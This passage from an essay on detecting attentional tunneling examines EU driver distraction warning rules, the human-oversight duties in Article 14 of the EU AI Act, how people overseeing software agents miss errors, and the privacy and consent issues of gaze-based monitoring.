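Attune's questions also cover only gaze shifts that happened, so they miss the failure to shift that is the problem in tunneling. To study tunneling, a researcher could replay the longest periods without a shift and ask what the person thought the other robot was doing, and could also include events that people might miss. Zhou and colleagues included no such events and did not define a correct way to divide attention, so their results cannot show whether anyone tunneled.

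### What the driver distraction rules detect

In cars, gaze-based warnings are already a legal requirement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), distraction warning systems became compulsory in the European Union for new types of vehicle in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026. The thresholds are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023):

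| Speed | Longest look down before a warning | Distance traveled in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 meters at 50 km/h |
| 20 km/h or more | 6 seconds | 33 meters at 20 km/h |

Manufacturers may add up to 1.5 seconds in conditions that make the driver's gaze harder to measure. At 130 km/h, a car travels 126 meters in 3.5 seconds.

Looking down means looking at the region more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, which usually includes the driver's lap and the gear shifter. By default, this region does not include the windshield, the side windows, or a margin of 10 degrees around them. The system must give a visual warning along with a sound or a vibration. Drivers can turn the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the vehicle.

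This is an explicit rule of the kind described earlier, so its errors are easy to predict. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for three seconds and then at the road for one could continue for an hour without a warning, because the timer may restart after every look at the road. The Commission limited the rules to long visual distraction because the technology was immature. It plans to adopt further requirements for intermittent and non-visual distraction by July 2027.

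The rule also misses tunneling that happens while the driver is looking at the road. For example, a driver might watch a wobbling cyclist on the right for several seconds and fail to notice a child stepping off the curb on the left. The driver is looking through the windshield the whole time, so the timer never starts. Applying the same time limit to the windshield would not work, because drivers are supposed to look through it almost continuously. A system would need to identify which hazards were present and track which of them the driver had checked.

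The same gap affects head-up displays, which in aircraft have made pilots slightly worse at noticing unexpected events during landing. In a car, the symbols appear on or near the windshield, where a long look does not normally count as distraction. The approval test also does not list head-up displays among the places for the test driver to look.

More precise eye tracking would solve only part of this problem, because a driver can look in the right direction without noticing what is there. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review of more than 175 behavioral studies, describes "looked but failed to see" accidents, in which a driver pulls out in front of an approaching motorcycle or car without noticing it. These often happen at T-intersections. Drivers can miss a motorcycle this way because it is small and blends into the road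 markings and signposts behind it.

Driving researchers also use "visual tunneling" in a narrower sense than Wickens's, to mean that high workload reduces what people can see at the edges of their vision. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that more recent work disputes this effect and suggests that workload makes people worse at detecting things everywhere, including straight ahead, because tasks interfere with each other. If so, designers of detectors should not assume that busy drivers miss only things far from where they are looking.

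The thresholds do not always apply to drivers who are supervising automation. A manufacturer may have the warning system switch off when the car is driving itself, or when it is controlling both speed and steering with the driver's help. The car must then have another suitable system for monitoring the driver, but these rules do not set time limits for that system.

An official spot check needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or beard. The check can confirm that warnings appear when they should, but a test with one cooperative driver provides little evidence of how often the system fails in ordinary use. The Commission also expects manufacturers to provide evidence that the system works for a defined range of drivers and seating positions.

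### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a more general approach to oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the text of the Act's human oversight rules, states that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people responsible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

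- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

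Automation bias and tunneling can lead to the same missed error in different ways. An overseer with automation bias accepts the output too readily, whereas one who is tunneling may distrust the system and spend 20 minutes checking one suspicious result while a worse one goes through. Reminding the tunneling overseer not to trust the machine would not help, and might make them check the first result even longer.

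Article 14 does not mention tunneling, though the duty to enable effective monitoring could reasonably cover it. Unlike the driver rules, it sets no time limit and does not require anyone to measure attention. That makes sense because the law covers both exam grading and power grids, and no single threshold would suit both. But it leaves providers to decide what counts as effective oversight. A stop button, for example, is useful only if the overseer notices the problem in time.

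Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second person can catch what the first one missed, especially if they have not heard the first one's conclusion. Otherwise, both may look only for evidence that supports it.

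### How overseeing software agents differs

Evidence from aircraft, robots and cars applies only indirectly to people who oversee software agents. Some of the methods should still carry over, but others depend on conditions that are common in a cockpit and rare when overseeing software agents.

Unlike a cockpit, an agent's log has no fixed instruments, and a line may scroll off the screen within seconds. Researchers could instead assign gaze to pieces of content, such as a particular command or a changed file, wherever they appear on the screen. Attune similarly matches gaze with what each robot was doing at the time. Text is still harder to divide than a cockpit, because the important part may be a single word in a long paragraph.

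Probably nobody knows how often an agent makes a serious mistake in a particular job, and the rate can change whenever the developer updates the agent. If the error rate is uncertain by a factor of 100, the formula for the optimal checking interval gives a result that is uncertain by a factor of 10. Crandall and colleagues could observe everything in the robot simulation and still had to correct their model after a change to a computer mouse.

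The harm from neglect may also grow differently with software agents. In that simulation, a neglected robot mostly wasted time until the last minute, when the operator could lose it altogether. A software agent can keep working on a mistaken assumption, and other agents may use its results, so an error that would take a minute to fix at first might take a day to fix later.

The most serious difficulty for gaze-based detectors is fixation on a hypothesis. Suppose an engineer believes that a website is slow because of its database, and asks three agents to investigate. She reads all three logs for signs of a database problem and overlooks a line reporting the changed network setting that is slowing the site. Her eyes move often and cover every log, so her switching rate and area count look normal. She may even have looked directly at the line about the network setting.

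An experimenter could test for this by giving half of the participants a plausible but wrong explanation at the start, then showing everyone the same logs, including one line that contradicts it. If those given the wrong explanation missed the line much more often, this would show the effect of the explanation and not just how hard the line was to spot. The experimenter could also ask participants to write down their current explanation every few minutes, although this might prompt them to reconsider it.

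Neglect is also easier to detect in some ways when people oversee software, because the computer can record exactly what they opened. A program can then check a rule such as "the overseer does not approve a change before opening it" without an eye tracker. This rule would catch some cases of neglect with almost no extra effort, but it would not show whether the person read or understood the change.

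Agents are also easier to interrupt than aircraft, because they can often pause before doing something irreversible, such as deleting data. The system could use the pause to show the overseer what they have not yet checked. If it paused too often, though, overseers might start approving everything without reading it.

To measure how often overseers miss errors, researchers could plant some in an agent's output, as they insert probes in a flight simulator. They would need to use a copy of the real system, so that missed errors do no harm, and they should keep the planted errors rare, as with any probe. Comparing people who oversee one agent with people who oversee several would also be useful, because the robot study suggests that many people would take on more agents than they can handle.

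### Privacy and consent

A system that monitors attention also collects information about the person. Gaze records can show what someone reads and how long they take, and heart rate may reveal illness or stress. An employer could use the same recordings to rank or discipline workers.

The driver rules deal with this partly by limiting what the system may do with its data. The European Commission allows it to use a camera but not to identify the person. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed system. It must also comply with EU data protection law.

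These limits make it harder to adapt a detector to individuals, which could reduce its errors, because a system that cannot identify its user has no access to that person's earlier recordings. But the driver rules allow a system up to a minute of driving to calibrate, so it can adapt to the driver without identifying them. A workplace system could do the same at the start of each shift and delete the baseline at the end, though a minute may be too short for some measures, such as resting heart rate.

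Attune raises the problem more directly, because its purpose is to build a profile of each operator. Participants in the study expressed concerns about privacy. Zhou and colleagues warn that repeated sessions could produce increasingly detailed profiles, which an employer might reuse for surveillance. They recommend that such systems state clearly:

- what the data are for
- who has access to them, and how far anyone may share the raw gaze video
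- how long the operator of the system may keep them
- when it will delete them after calibration

Consent is less straightforward at work than in a laboratory. The participants in the Attune study were paid volunteers who did not depend on the researchers for their jobs. An employee may agree to wear an eye tracker because refusing seems risky. Employers could make the choice freer by offering a less intrusive alternative, such as a rule based on which items the person has opened, and letting people use it without giving a reason.

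Judging workers by a detector's output would also be unfair if most of its alarms were false, as can happen when tunneling is rare. Workers who knew that a manager would see their data might start looking around the screen just to avoid being flagged. Their switching rate would then rise even if they weren't noticing more, which would make the detector less useful for safety.
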